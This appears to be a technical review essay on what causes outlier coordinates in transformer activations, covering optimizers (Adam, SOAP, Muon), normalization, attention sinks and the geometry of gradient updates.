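Raising the constant ε in Adam's denominator, √v̂ + ε, gradually weakens the rescaling. If two weights have constant gradients of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶, both move by nearly the full learning rate η at each step when ε = 10⁻⁸. When ε = 10⁻⁵, the first still moves by 0.99η, but the second moves by only 0.09η. If ε is much larger than every gradient, the denominator is almost the same for all weights, and Adam becomes SGD with momentum.

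He et al. trained 130-million-parameter transformers with several values of ε and three seeds for each. Kurtosis fell steadily as ε rose from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴, and training was no slower for values below 3 × 10⁻⁴. In a 7-billion-parameter model, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ reduced peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10 but slowed training significantly.

These results fit the idea that Adam's rescaling causes outliers. But a larger ε also shortens the optimizer's steps, which could explain some of the effect, since He et al. found that a lower learning rate reduces outliers too.

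### Rotating Adam's axes with the gradient

SOAP, a more informative alternative, runs AdamW along the eigenvectors of the matrices that the optimizer Shampoo builds from past gradients. When a function-preserving rotation turns the gradients, these eigenvectors turn as well, so SOAP does not depend on the axes of the residual stream. It keeps Adam's separate step sizes and learns at least as much per step as AdamW.

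He and colleagues compared the two optimizers by training 125-million-parameter versions of OPT, a family of language models from Meta, on about 12 billion tokens. The models below have the standard "Pre-LN" design, with a LayerNorm before each layer. The first four rows are cumulative, each adding one change to the row above. The last row replaces AdamW with SOAP and returns ε to 10⁻⁸. The last column gives the perplexity after rounding weights and activations to 8-bit integers, which works badly when there are large outliers.

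| Training setup | Kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity with 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, default settings | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 ± 50.1 |
| No dropout | 46.7 | 15.53 | 105.9 ± 25.0 |
| Learning rate raised from 0.0004 to 0.001 | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 ± 10.7 |
| ε raised from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 ± 87.5 |
| SOAP instead of AdamW | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 ± 0.12 |

This table uses the kurtosis measure that runs from 1 to d, on which a model without special axes should score between 1 and 3. SOAP comes close to this range and has the best perplexity at both precisions, so slow or incomplete training cannot explain its low kurtosis, though it might explain plain SGD's. The remaining excess above 3 could come from LayerNorm's per-coordinate gains.

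Raising ε here reduced kurtosis only from 61.4 to 43.6, and the 8-bit perplexity rose from 59 to 216. Kurtosis averaged over layers evidently doesn't capture everything that makes a model hard to round. The 8-bit figures are also noisy, and their ± values show variation across three random choices of the data used to set the rounding ranges, not across three training runs.

Removing dropout nearly doubled kurtosis. Dropout therefore seems to discourage outliers, perhaps because it can erase a signal that sits on a single coordinate.

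He and colleagues also ran AdamW and AdaFactor, another coordinate-wise optimizer, in 130-million-parameter transformers without learned gains. Both produced fewer outliers when they worked along Shampoo's eigenvectors instead of the standard axes. The difference between AdamW and SOAP persisted across batch sizes.

The experiment with plain SGD used a six-layer MLP that classifies small images, a task on which SGD learns as fast as Adam. Kurtosis reached about 40 in some layers with Adam, but it was always lower with SGD and sometimes fell during training. So outliers are not specific to transformers, and SGD can avoid them without extra training time.

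### Muon and the parts it leaves to Adam

Muon offers another test because its updates to a weight matrix do not depend on the choice of axes, and it trains large models efficiently. However, AdamW usually still trains the embeddings and gains, as in the experiments in *Convergence of Practical Muon* (2026).

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how this division affects outliers by training models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens.

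| Training setup | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon for the embeddings as well | 361.35 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings, a single gain and an embedding projection | 0.04 |

Switching the internal matrices to Muon reduced excess kurtosis by only 13 per cent. Also using a single normalization gain reduced it much further, to 67, and using an embedding projection instead reduced it to 703, but only all three changes together eliminated the outliers. Park and colleagues also trained a model with all three changes on a trillion tokens, and it remained free of outliers.

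Embeddings write directly to the residual stream, and Adam rescales each coordinate of each token's vector separately, so it can favour the same stream axes for thousands of tokens at once. Muon does not undo this in later layers. The gradient of a matrix that reads from the stream is a sum of products between the stream vector x and the error signals at the layer's outputs, so if one coordinate of x is very large, the corresponding column of the gradient is large too. The gradients Muon receives therefore already single out that axis, even though Muon itself treats all directions alike. Per-coordinate gains can similarly single out an axis.

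Park and colleagues kept Adam for the embeddings because using Muon there reduced training throughput by another 6 per cent, and because earlier work had found that models converge better with Adam there. Their embedding projection is a learned d × d matrix between the embedding and the stream, with a second one before the unembedding. It starts out orthogonal. Adam then works along the embedding's axes, which differ from the stream's, much as the fixed rotations of Elhage and colleagues separated the stream's axes from those of the layers. After training, one can multiply the projections into the embedding and unembedding matrices, so the finished model has the usual structure.

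*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) cautions that the optimizer's contribution to this recipe must be separated from the architecture's. The table partly separates them, since changing the optimizer for the internal matrices had little effect while the gains and Adam-trained embeddings remained. However, the results lack a model with a single gain and embedding projections that uses Adam throughout, so they do not show how much Muon contributes once the other two changes are in place.

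Other measurements support the same conclusion but show smaller effects. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) compares optimizers in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and reports that Muon consistently gives the lowest max-to-median ratio. A higher learning rate raised the ratio for every optimizer, so part of the difference between two optimizers could come from their learning rates.

*Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares Muon with Adam for fine-tuning through LoRA adapters. Muon gave lower activation kurtosis on four benchmarks and slightly higher on at least one other, but all the differences were small. This is a weak test because LoRA freezes the original weights, and any outliers those weights produce are already there before fine-tuning starts. A commenter on the post by Caples and Neuhaus similarly predicted that a model switched from Adam to SGD partway through training would keep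 its special axes, since nothing in SGD works against them.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models that now use Muon, and describes the same split of parameters between Muon and AdamW. If the results at 1.4 billion parameters carry over to these models, Muon alone will not have prevented outliers in them.

### From axis-dependent updates to huge coordinates

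Most of these experiments change the optimizer and measure the result, so they don't show how Adam's dependence on the axes produces a few enormous coordinates. He et al. tried to break this process down by calculating how each training step changes kurtosis. They define kurtosis as m₄/m₂², where m₂ and m₄ are the averages, over coordinates, of the second and fourth powers of each coordinate's root-mean-square activation.

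For a single token, the calculation is a binomial expansion. If a training step changes a coordinate from x to x + δ, its fourth power becomes

(x + δ)⁴ = x⁴ + 4x³δ + 6x²δ² + 4xδ³ + δ⁴

The change δ is roughly proportional to the learning rate η, so the terms after x⁴ scale with η, η², η³ and η⁴. The linear term can be positive or negative, depending on whether the step moves the coordinate away from zero or towards it. The quadratic term is never negative, so it accumulates even if successive steps point in opposite directions. With several tokens there are more terms, but they can be grouped by power of η in the same way, and the quadratic part is still never negative.

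He and colleagues added up these terms over training in 130-million-parameter models, with momentum turned off (β₁ = 0) to separate the contributions of individual steps. In the standard Pre-LN model, the quadratic term accounted for most of the growth in m₄, and the cubic and quartic terms were much smaller. Lowering the learning rate, raising ε and switching to SOAP each reduced both the quadratic term and kurtosis. He and colleagues present this as a consistent explanation for their separate findings.

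With ordinary momentum (β₁ = 0.9), however, the linear term dominated. This is partly because of how growth is divided between the two terms. Moving a coordinate by 2δ in one step contributes 24x²δ² to the quadratic term, while moving it by δ twice contributes only about 12x²δ². The other 12x²δ² appears in the linear term of the second step, 4(x + δ)³δ. Momentum makes successive steps point in similar directions, so it shifts growth from the quadratic term to the linear one. Since practical training uses momentum, the dominance of the quadratic term is a special case.

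Growth in m₄ does not necessarily raise kurtosis either, because m₂ grows at the same time. Suppose a step changes every coordinate by a random amount of the same typical size δ. Then m₂ increases by δ² and m₄ by about 6m₂δ², and a kurtosis of κ changes by about

(6 − 2κ) δ²/m₂

This is positive below 3 and negative above it. Equal random changes would therefore pull kurtosis towards 3, even though the quadratic term is always positive. Kurtosis can reach 100 or 1,000 only if the steps are larger, or more consistent in direction, on the coordinates that are already large. He and colleagues found that the quadratic term was also large in a transformer block they had redesigned to avoid outliers, but a falling linear term and a rapid increase in m₂ kept kurtosis low.

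Kaul and colleagues found that a model's largest weights are those that act on its outlier coordinates, such as the rows of the output matrices that write to them. Those weights must have moved further than the others. Adam seldom moves a weight by much more than the learning rate η in one step, so they probably moved in a consistent direction for a long time. Unlike SGD, Adam also moves a weight with a tiny but consistent gradient as fast as one with a large gradient. This could allow a small, consistent gradient along one axis to produce an outlier, especially if many layers share that axis. Adam's behavior does not explain why the gradient would be consistent for only a few coordinates.

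*S2D* (2026) describes outlier magnitudes as preventable artifacts of AdamW, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. It argues in part that outliers disappear when the basis is rotated. But rotation does not change a vector's length, so their disappearance does not explain why the vector is long.

The size of the outliers also depends on the task. He and colleagues used AdamW to train a vision transformer with 86 million parameters and the usual Pre-LN design. Its kurtosis, averaged over layers, peaked at only about 20 and then fell sharply. Language models of similar size and design reach far higher values, and He and colleagues conclude that neither the architecture nor AdamW explains the difference.

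## What normalization, attention and the training objective contribute

Normalization, attention and the training objective can all change the size of outlier coordinates, even when they treat every direction of the residual stream alike. Transformers without normalization on the stream have far smaller outliers than standard ones, although both are trained with Adam. The architecture and the task probably make the stream very large in one direction, and a coordinate-wise optimizer then aligns that direction with a coordinate axis.

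### Changing the normalization step

He and colleagues compared LayerNorm, RMSNorm and RMSNorm without trainable gains in models with 130 million parameters. Outliers developed with all three. They also developed in "Post-Norm" models, which, unlike the usual Pre-Norm design, normalize the stream after adding each layer's output. The version without gains had the highest kurtosis, so the gains cannot be the main cause of the outliers.

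Gains can still make outliers worse. When Kaul and colleagues replaced per-coordinate gains with a single gain, kurtosis fell from 230 to 140. Other design choices had effects of a similar size. In their models with LayerNorm and no biases, kurtosis was 264 with learned position vectors, 283 with no position encoding and 392 with rotary encoding. Each figure comes from a single short run, so the smaller differences may be chance.

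### The Outlier Protected block

Removing normalization altogether is harder than changing it, because transformers without it usually train slowly or become unstable. A fair comparison needs a model without normalization that learns equally well. He and colleagues designed one, built from what they call the Outlier Protected block:

x̂ = x + β·Attention(x)

x ← x̂ + β·MLP(αx̂)

It replaces the benefits of normalization in these ways:

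- The factor β, which is below 1 and shrinks with the square root of the number of layers, scales down what each layer adds to the stream. Pre-Norm has a similar effect at the start of training.
- Each attention head normalizes its queries and keys. Otherwise the attention scores can grow until each token attends to only one other token, which destabilizes training.
- An optional factor α keeps the inputs to the MLP's nonlinearity at a typical size of 1.

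In tests on a collection of books, the new block performed about as well as the standard one. Its perplexity was 18.9 against 19.1 at 100 million parameters, and the two tied at 320 million (16.2) and 1.2 billion (13.9).

In the 1.2-billion-parameter models, kurtosis peaked above 1,000 in one layer of the standard model but only at around 20 with the new block. He et al. describe the gap as up to four orders of magnitude in some layers. This must be an overstatement, because their measure runs from 1 to the model's width, here 2,048, so the largest possible gap is a factor of about 2,000.

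The new block also kept kurtosis lower in longer and larger runs. In 1.2-billion-parameter models trained on 90 billion tokens, kurtosis was at least ten times lower with the new block throughout training. At 7 billion parameters, kurtosis averaged over layers exceeded 600 in the standard model and stayed below 10 with the new block, at about the same loss. The 7-billion-parameter models saw only 6 billion tokens, a small fraction of normal training. Kurtosis usually rose slowly with the new block, so larger outliers could still appear later.

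The block changes several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from removing normalization. Scaling down the layers' outputs in a standard 1.2-billion-parameter model reduced peak kurtosis by a factor of about ten and raised perplexity by 0.2. That is a large part of the effect, but kurtosis remained higher than with the new block. He and colleagues also found more direct evidence against normalization. When they put a single LayerNorm back after the last block, kurtosis rose in the few blocks just before it and hardly changed in earlier ones.

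Normalization without gains treats all directions alike, so removing it cannot remove a preference for one coordinate. Normalization must affect outliers in some other way.

### Similar tokens and high kurtosis

He and colleagues found a possible route in an identity that links kurtosis to the similarity between tokens. Let X be a matrix with one row for each of n tokens and one column for each of d coordinates, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. XXᵀ contains the dot products between tokens, and XᵀX contains those between coordinates. The squared entries of both matrices have the same sum, because moving a factor from the front of a product to the back does not change the trace:

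tr(XᵀX·XᵀX) = tr(XXᵀ·XXᵀ)

The diagonal entries of XᵀX are n·sⱼ², where sⱼ is the root-mean-square activation of coordinate j. Their squares add up to n² times the sum of sⱼ⁴, which is n²d·Kurt. Separating the diagonal from the rest gives

n²d·Kurt + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (XᵀX)ᵢⱼ² = sum of squared entries of XXᵀ

The identity is easier to read when every token's vector has length √d, as it does after normalization without gains. Each entry of XXᵀ is then d times the cosine between two tokens. Dividing by n²d gives

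Kurt + C = d × (average squared cosine between tokens)

C comes from the off-diagonal entries of XᵀX and is large when different coordinates vary together. The average includes each token's cosine with itself, so the right-hand side is d/n if all the tokens are perpendicular and d if they are identical.

If tokens have very different vectors, their large values tend to fall on different coordinates, so averaging over tokens evens them out. If all the tokens have nearly the same vector, a coordinate that is large for one is large for all, so averaging does not reduce it. The following example has two tokens and a width of 2.

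| Token vectors | Average squared cosine | Kurtosis | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1.41, 0) and (1.41, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last two rows show why the argument is not rigorous. Both have identical tokens and the same sum, but in the last row all of the increase goes into C. Rotating the vectors by 45 degrees turns one case into the other. Similarity fixes the sum, and the vectors' orientation relative to the axes determines how much of it is kurtosis. In a wide model whose tokens all share one random direction, kurtosis would be only about 3. He and colleagues acknowledge that C could absorb the increase and report that the link is less clear with optimizers that are not coordinate-wise.

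Because C cannot be negative, the identity implies that kurtosis cannot exceed d times the average squared cosine. Keeping tokens different therefore prevents extreme kurtosis, whatever the optimizer does.

In the standard 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer with the highest kurtosis also had the most similar tokens, and the two quantities peaked at around the same time. The average similarity exceeded 0.8, which puts the sum between about 1,300 and 2,048. Kurtosis was over 1,000, compared with about 3 for a randomly oriented direction, so it made up roughly half of the sum or more. Something had aligned the shared direction with the axes. But kurtosis and similarity are only correlated here, and the high kurtosis could be causing the similarity, because a large constant value on one coordinate makes all the tokens more alike.

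The training task may limit how similar token vectors become. In the final layers, kurtosis was rarely extreme and was similar with both blocks. The model may need distinct vectors there, as He and colleagues suggest, because nearly identical vectors would make it hard to predict different next tokens.

### Attention sinks and massive activations

Attention can also make tokens more alike. If every head attended only to the first token, each head would add the same vector to the stream at every position. Many heads come close to this. In GPT-2 Medium, Kaul and colleagues found that the first token received 52 per cent of all attention. It was the most attended token for 76 per cent of pairs of a head and an attending token, and for up to 98 per cent in some Llama models.

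A token that collects attention in this way is called an attention sink. Kaul and colleagues attribute sinks to the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1. Because of this constraint, a head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token is the only one that all tokens can attend to. When the researchers lifted this restriction for the first ten tokens, the fifth token became the sink in the example they show.

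Sinks often have massive activations, which occur at only a few tokens, unlike outlier coordinates. The two overlap, since in GPT-2 Medium the same coordinates are large at every position but most extreme at the first. To find out whether they share a cause, Kaul and colleagues trained models with softmax-1, which adds 1 to the denominator:

weight of token i = exp(aᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(aⱼ))

Here aᵢ is the attention score of token i. The extra 1 acts like an additional token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. If a head attends over two tokens that each have a score of −3, the standard softmax gives each a weight of 0.5, while softmax-1 gives each about 0.05, so the head can add almost nothing to the output.

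The table shows the effect in models trained with Adam. The second column gives the share of head–token combinations in which the first token gets the most attention. The activation figures are the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers.

| Model and softmax | First token most attended | Kurtosis, first token | Largest activation, later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, 60 million, standard | 49% | 314 | 267 |
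| GPT-2 style, 60 million, softmax-1 | 2% | 106 | 259 |
| GPT-2 style, 130 million, standard | 53% | 515 | 1,015 |
| GPT-2 style, 130 million, softmax-1 | 2% | 175 | 968 |
| Llama-2 style, 130 million, standard | 11% | 435 | 1,627 |
| Llama-2 style, 130 million, softmax-1 | 2% | 208 | 1,229 |

Softmax-1 nearly eliminated the sinks, but the outliers on later tokens remained, and the kurtosis of those tokens rose slightly in all three models. This is good evidence that outlier coordinates do not need attention sinks. The data do not support Kaul and colleagues' stronger claim that the two phenomena are unrelated. Softmax-1 cut first-token kurtosis by between a half and two-thirds. Conversely, changing only the optimizer to OrthoAdam lowered the first token's share in the 130-million-parameter GPT-2-style model from 53 to 42 per cent.

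Gated attention gives heads another way to do nothing, by letting them scale their output towards zero. He and colleagues tested a gated design by Yelysei Bondarenko and colleagues in 125-million-parameter OPT models. With the default settings, gating lowered kurtosis from 25.6 to 4.5. Without dropout and with a higher learning rate, kurtosis was 28.8 with gating and 61.4 with standard attention.

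The two teams measure kurtosis differently, which may explain why these reductions seem to conflict with the softmax-1 results. He and colleagues first average each coordinate's squares over all tokens, so a few massive activations can dominate. If a coordinate is 1,000 at one token in 512 and 0 at the rest, its root-mean-square activation is about 44. Gating may therefore have removed mainly massive activations and left much of the outlier pattern on ordinary tokens.

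### Dominant columns and next-token prediction

The training objective may also affect the structure of the weights. In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) studied the product M = W_QᵀW_K, which gives the score xᵢᵀMxⱼ when token i attends to token j. Column k of M multiplies coordinate k of the attended token, and row k multiplies coordinate k of the attending token. They argue that next-token prediction produces a few columns with unusually large norms. Bidirectional training, in which models such as BERT predict hidden tokens from the text on both sides, should make M more symmetric.

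Their argument starts from the gradient. Each pair of tokens adds a matrix βxᵢxⱼᵀ to M, where token j provides context for predicting token i and β depends on the prediction error. Column k of this matrix is xᵢ multiplied by β and by coordinate k of xⱼ. For a context token that helps to predict many others, the expected squared lengths are proportional to

- column k: (variance of the context token's coordinate k) × (total variance of a predicted token)
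- row k: (variance of a predicted token's coordinate k) × (total variance of the context token)

The proof assumes that the context token's coordinates have equal variances and that the predicted tokens' coordinates have unequal ones. Any row with below-average variance is then shorter than the columns. Rows and columns swap roles when a token is predicted, so the result also requires most tokens to serve as context more often than they are predicted, which Saponati and colleagues assume. This may hold for most words in the vocabulary, but a minority would then have to be predicted more often than they serve as context, since every pair contains one token in each role.

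Even with these assumptions, the conclusion does not follow. Suppose the predicted tokens have variances of 9 and 1, and the context token has variances of 1 and 1. The expected squared lengths are then 10 and 10 for the columns but 18 and 2 for the rows, so the longest is a row. If both kinds of token had the same variances, row k and column k would have equal expected lengths. A later step of the proof states that row lengths vary more than column lengths, which is the opposite of what the theorem requires. The derivation also leaves out normalization and the softmax and assumes plain gradient descent.

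The measurements are more convincing than the proof. Saponati and colleagues add up the lengths of all unusually long rows and columns and calculate

(rows − columns) / (rows + columns)

which is −1 if only columns stand out and 1 if only rows do. Columns dominated more strongly in next-token models such as GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral than in bidirectional ones, and models for images and audio showed the same difference. To observe the effect during training, Saponati and colleagues also trained 12-layer models both ways on three text datasets. The next-token models again had stronger column dominance, especially in late layers, although the size of the difference varied between datasets. The objective, together with the restriction on which tokens can attend to which, therefore seems to matter.

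The training objective cannot explain why the dominant directions are columns, because columns exist only relative to the stored axes. Rotating the residual stream by R turns M into RMRᵀ. A symmetric M stays symmetric, so the finding about bidirectional models does not depend on the axes, but column lengths do. The squared lengths of the columns and rows are the diagonal entries of MᵀM and MMᵀ, which have the same eigenvalues. If columns stand out more than rows, the directions M weights most heavily in attended tokens must therefore lie closer to the axes than those for attending tokens. The objective can make these two sets of directions differ, but it does not refer to any axes. The proof assumes variances that differ along the stored axes, and plain gradient descent from Gaussian weights would have no reason to produce that alignment.

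Attention sinks may explain how next-token prediction could produce long columns. If most tokens attend to a first token whose massive activations are in a few coordinates, the updates βxᵢxⱼᵀ will be largest in the corresponding columns. But something else would first have to align the massive activations with the coordinate axes.

### Normalization and the optimizer together

He and colleagues suggest that the extreme outliers in large language models come from an interaction between pre-normalization and coordinate-wise optimization. The table compares kurtosis in their OPT models trained with AdamW and with SOAP, an optimizer that does not depend on the residual stream's axes. All of these models were trained without dropout at the higher learning rate.

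| Block | AdamW | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Pre-Norm | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| Gated attention | 28.8 | 16.7 |
| Outlier Protected | 12.0 | 1.2 |

Replacing the standard block with the Outlier Protected one lowers kurtosis by 49 points with AdamW but by only 4 with SOAP. This is consistent with normalization mainly affecting how strongly tokens share a large direction, and AdamW aligning that direction with an axis. The new block with SOAP had the best perplexity after rounding to 8 bits (14.87), although gated attention with SOAP was slightly better at standard precision (14.65 against 14.71).

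The interaction also helps to reconcile these results with those of Elhage and colleagues, who concluded that normalization was not the cause. They changed the form of normalization but never removed it, so they could not see what happens without it. However, pre-normalization may be too narrow a description of the architectural cause, since Post-Norm models develop outliers too. Gated attention does not fully fit the pattern either, because with SOAP it had higher kurtosis than the standard block. The study by He and colleagues used only AdamW to train its models with 1.2 and 7 billion parameters and left SOAP at those sizes to future work.

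## How training sets the singular directions of a weight matrix

Training gives weight matrices preferred input and output directions even when the optimizer does not favour the coordinate axes, because every gradient combines the activations entering a matrix with the errors backpropagated to its output. In simple linear models, gradient descent strengthens the largest components first, whereas Muon and Adam strengthen them more evenly. Neighbouring layers of a residual network also receive similar gradients, so their leading singular directions tend to align.

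### Gradients as sums of outer products

Suppose a matrix W turns the activation aₜ of token t into yₜ = Waₜ. Backpropagation computes an error signal δₜ, the derivative of the loss with respect to yₜ. The gradient of W is

Σₜ δₜaₜᵀ

Each term is an outer product, so its rows are all multiples of aₜ and its columns are all multiples of δₜ. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, write the sum as GAᵀ, where the columns of G are the error signals and those of A are the activations. Gradient descent can therefore change W's response only to directions the activations span, and can add output only in directions the error signals span. If the activations concentrate in a few directions, the input singular directions drift towards them. The output singular directions drift in the same way towards the directions in which the errors concentrate.

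A matrix that reads from the residual stream takes stream vectors as its input activations, so the stream's statistics shape the matrix's input directions. For a matrix that writes to the stream, it is instead the error signals that are in the stream's coordinates.

For example, if two tokens have activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) and error signals (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the two outer products sum to a gradient with rows (3.8, 3.4) and (0.6, 1.8). Its singular values are 5.37 and 0.89. The leading input direction is at 45 degrees to the first axis, halfway between the activations, and the leading output direction is at 18 degrees, halfway between the errors.

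Now let W start with rows (0, 0) and (0, −1), so both of its leading directions lie on the second axis. If the gradient stayed the same and the learning rate were 0.1, gradient descent would turn them as follows.

| Steps | Angle of leading input direction | Angle of leading output direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 90° |
| 1 | 82° | 72° |
| 10 | 49° | 26° |
| 100 | 45° | 19° |

The final directions come from the data and have nothing to do with the axes.

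Contributions from different tokens can cancel, so concentrated activations do not guarantee this outcome. If the second error were (−1, 0), the gradient would have rows (2, −2) and (0, 0). Its leading input direction would be (0.71, −0.71), the direction in which the two activations are weakest.

### How closely updates follow the activations

Ruscio and Thompson checked for such cancellation in Pythia-410M, which has a width of 1,024. They briefly fine-tuned it in three ways: on ordinary text, on good responses to instructions, and on pairs of responses with one marked as preferred. The last method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. For the query and key matrices, they measured the share of an update's squared size that lay in the 50 leading activation directions, then divided it by the share expected by chance, 50/1,024,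 so a random update scores about 1.

| Quantity measured | Ordinary text | Good responses | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Gradient with errors paired with the wrong tokens | 9.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Adam's step | 5.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Total change in the weights | 6.7 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Sum of the gradients over the same run | 10.8 | 7.4 | 7.6 |

Pairing each error with the wrong activation hardly changed the result, so the activations mostly determine the gradient's direction on the input side. When the token contributions were summed, more than 90 per cent of their size cancelled, but equally inside and outside the leading directions. Adam then removed about half or more of the concentration. The last row estimates what gradient descent would have accumulated, using gradients from the Adam run rather than a separate run.

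*Dispelling the Curse of Singularities in Neural Network Optimizations* (2026) describes a feedback loop between weights and activations. In a 12-layer model, the leading input direction of the MLP weights quickly aligned with the leading direction of the average activations, and the cosine between them stayed between 0.6 and 1.0. The paper argues that the weights then amplify this direction, which makes later activations and gradients more concentrated. In one run with a high learning rate, the weights and activations became much more concentrated just as the loss jumped from 4 to 7. This timing fits the proposed loop, but instability from another source could have caused both changes.

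### Why strong components grow first

Gradients explain which directions training favours, but the speed of growth also depends on how the model uses its matrices. Attention scores depend on a product of query and key weights. The simplest model of such a product follows a single component with strength a in one matrix and b in the other. Its combined strength is s = ab, its target is s*, and the loss is ½(s* − ab)². Under gradient descent with very small steps,

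da/dt = b(s* − s) and db/dt = a(s* − s)

The product rule gives ds/dt = (a² + b²)(s* − s). If a and b start equal, they stay equal, so a² = b² = s and

ds/dt = 2s(s* − s)

Growth is slow at first because s is small, and it slows again near the target. Solving the equation shows that s/(s* − s) grows in proportion to exp(2s*t). A component that starts at s₀ therefore reaches half its target at

t = ln((s* − s₀)/s₀) / (2s*)

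Starting from 0.01, a component with a target of 4 reaches half its target at t ≈ 0.75, while one with a target of 1 takes until t ≈ 2.30. When the larger component reaches 99 per cent of its target, the smaller one is at only 12 per cent, or 0.4 per cent if both start at 0.0001. Stopping training then would leave a product with one dominant singular direction, even though the target has two.

### Muon and Adam spread the growth

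Muon makes all nonzero singular values of its update equal. In an idealized version without momentum, a and b grow at a constant rate, so √s increases linearly with time until it reaches its target. The table compares this with gradient descent for the same two components, with Muon's rate set to 1. The time units of the two columns are not comparable.

| | Gradient descent | Idealized Muon |
|---|---|---|
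| Target-4 component reaches half its target | 0.75 | 1.31 |
| Target-1 component reaches half its target | 2.30 | 0.61 |
| Progress of the target-1 component when the other reaches half | 4% | 100% |

Singh proved the general version of this contrast and tested its consequences on the matrix-recovery task, using targets with three strong components and a varying amount of weak ones. Muon recovered the target better than gradient descent when the weak components made up less than about 4 per cent of the target's squared size, and gradient descent did better above that. Adam did worse than both throughout.

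Adam also gives small gradients relatively large steps, but for each weight rather than each singular direction. If the singular directions lie on the axes, a sign update matches idealized Muon's. Otherwise it can create new directions. For example, the matrix with rows (−0.5, −1.5, −2.5), (0.5, −0.5, −1.5) and (1.5, 0.5, −0.5) has two nonzero singular values, because its rows differ only by multiples of (1, 1, 1), but replacing each entry with its sign gives a matrix with three.

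Singh found this spreading in the modular-addition transformer from the twin experiment. The random starting weights already use every available direction in a head, so Singh measured the effective rank of the change in W_QᵀW_K. Effective rank is roughly the number of singular directions that account for most of a matrix's size.

| Optimizer | Effective rank of the learned change |
|---|---|
| SGD | 12.3 |
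| Adam with one shared scale | 14.2 |
| Adam | 17.1 |

Sharing one scale across all weights closes about 60 per cent of the gap between Adam and SGD. With very small steps, Adam with a shared scale would follow the same path as gradient descent, so the rest of the gap probably comes from the finite step size or from differences in how far each run progressed. These figures are averages over all heads and three seeds of a very small model. A higher rank is not necessarily worse.

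In the matrix-recovery task, the effective rank was 14.5 with Adam, 9.0 with row pooling and 5.4 with a shared scale. Row pooling closed about 60 per cent of the gap in rank between Adam and a shared scale, and about 30 per cent of the gap in recovery error.

### Where the linear model stops applying

The growth equation depends on assumptions that transformers do not meet. It assumes that components start close to zero, but a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix whose entries have the usual standard deviation of 0.02 starts with singular values up to about 2.6. A component that starts near its target size has no long delay. The equation also treats components as independent, which requires both factors to share the target's singular directions from the start, and random weights do not share them. Finally, it assumes a fixed target, while in a transformer the best value for one matrix changes as the other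 layers train.

*Dispelling the Curse of Singularities in Neural Network Optimizations* proves that gradient updates strengthen the alignment between weights and activations in a one-layer transformer. The proof replaces the softmax with a linear approximation, omits normalization and keeps the query and key matrices identical. It also assumes that the leading directions are already strongly aligned, so it cannot explain how the alignment begins.

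Linear networks can also behave differently in kind from nonlinear ones. Without a nonlinearity, the stream between two layers can rotate on its own. Layer l multiplies the stream by I + Wₗ, and

(I + Wₗ₊₁)Rᵀ · R(I + Wₗ) = (I + Wₗ₊₁)(I + Wₗ)

In a linear network, both layers' weights can absorb a rotation, including its effect on the skip path, so nothing in the loss keeps the singular directions of different layers aligned. A transformer's layers must share one rotation because a nonlinear layer cannot produce the linear correction that the skip path would otherwise need.

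### Why neighbouring layers share directions

Jeong and colleagues used this difference to explain why the leading singular directions of neighbouring layers agree in trained models. They mainly studied a 16-layer network of width 256 that classifies handwritten digits, with layers of the form

h ← h + ReLU(Wh)

The skip path passes error signals back almost unchanged, so neighbouring layers receive similar errors. It also gives them similar inputs, which by the outer-product formula should matter most for the input directions. In the first backward pass, before any weight update, the leading input directions of neighbouring layers' gradients already had an average cosine of 0.95. The corresponding directions of the weights aligned only during training.

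The next table gives this average cosine for the sum of all gradients and for the final weights, with Adam as the optimizer and three seeds per network.

| Network | Summed gradients | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip path and ReLU | 0.961 | 0.959 | 97.6% |
| ReLU without skip path | 0.106 | 0.360 | 72.7% |
| Skip path, no nonlinearity | 0.851 | 0.257 | 90.9% |
| Skip path, fixed scaling of each coordinate | 0.857 | 0.163 | 91.3% |
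| Skip path, fixed reordering of coordinates | 0.840 | 0.138 | 91.4% |
| Skip path, rotation-equivariant nonlinearity | 0.480 | 0.435 | 95.7% |
| Skip path, LayerNorm, no other nonlinearity | 0.733 | 0.665 | 92.4% |

The gradients do not agree without the skip path. If the nonlinearity is removed instead, the gradients agree but the weights do not, which Jeong and colleagues attribute to drift. Rotating the stream between two layers does not change the training loss, so the gradient has no component along that rotation. Adam adds movement along it by scaling each weight's gradient separately. In a linear network with tiny starting weights, this movement made up 38 to 86 per cent of the size of each update.

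In that network, the agreement between layers reached 0.99 after one pass through the data, then collapsed to about 0.19. When the researchers removed the drift from every update, agreement stayed between 0.83 and 0.93 while the unmodified run fell to 0.16. It still declined to 0.53 by the end of training, and they did not identify why. This is fairly direct evidence that drift causes the collapse, though each run used a single seed.

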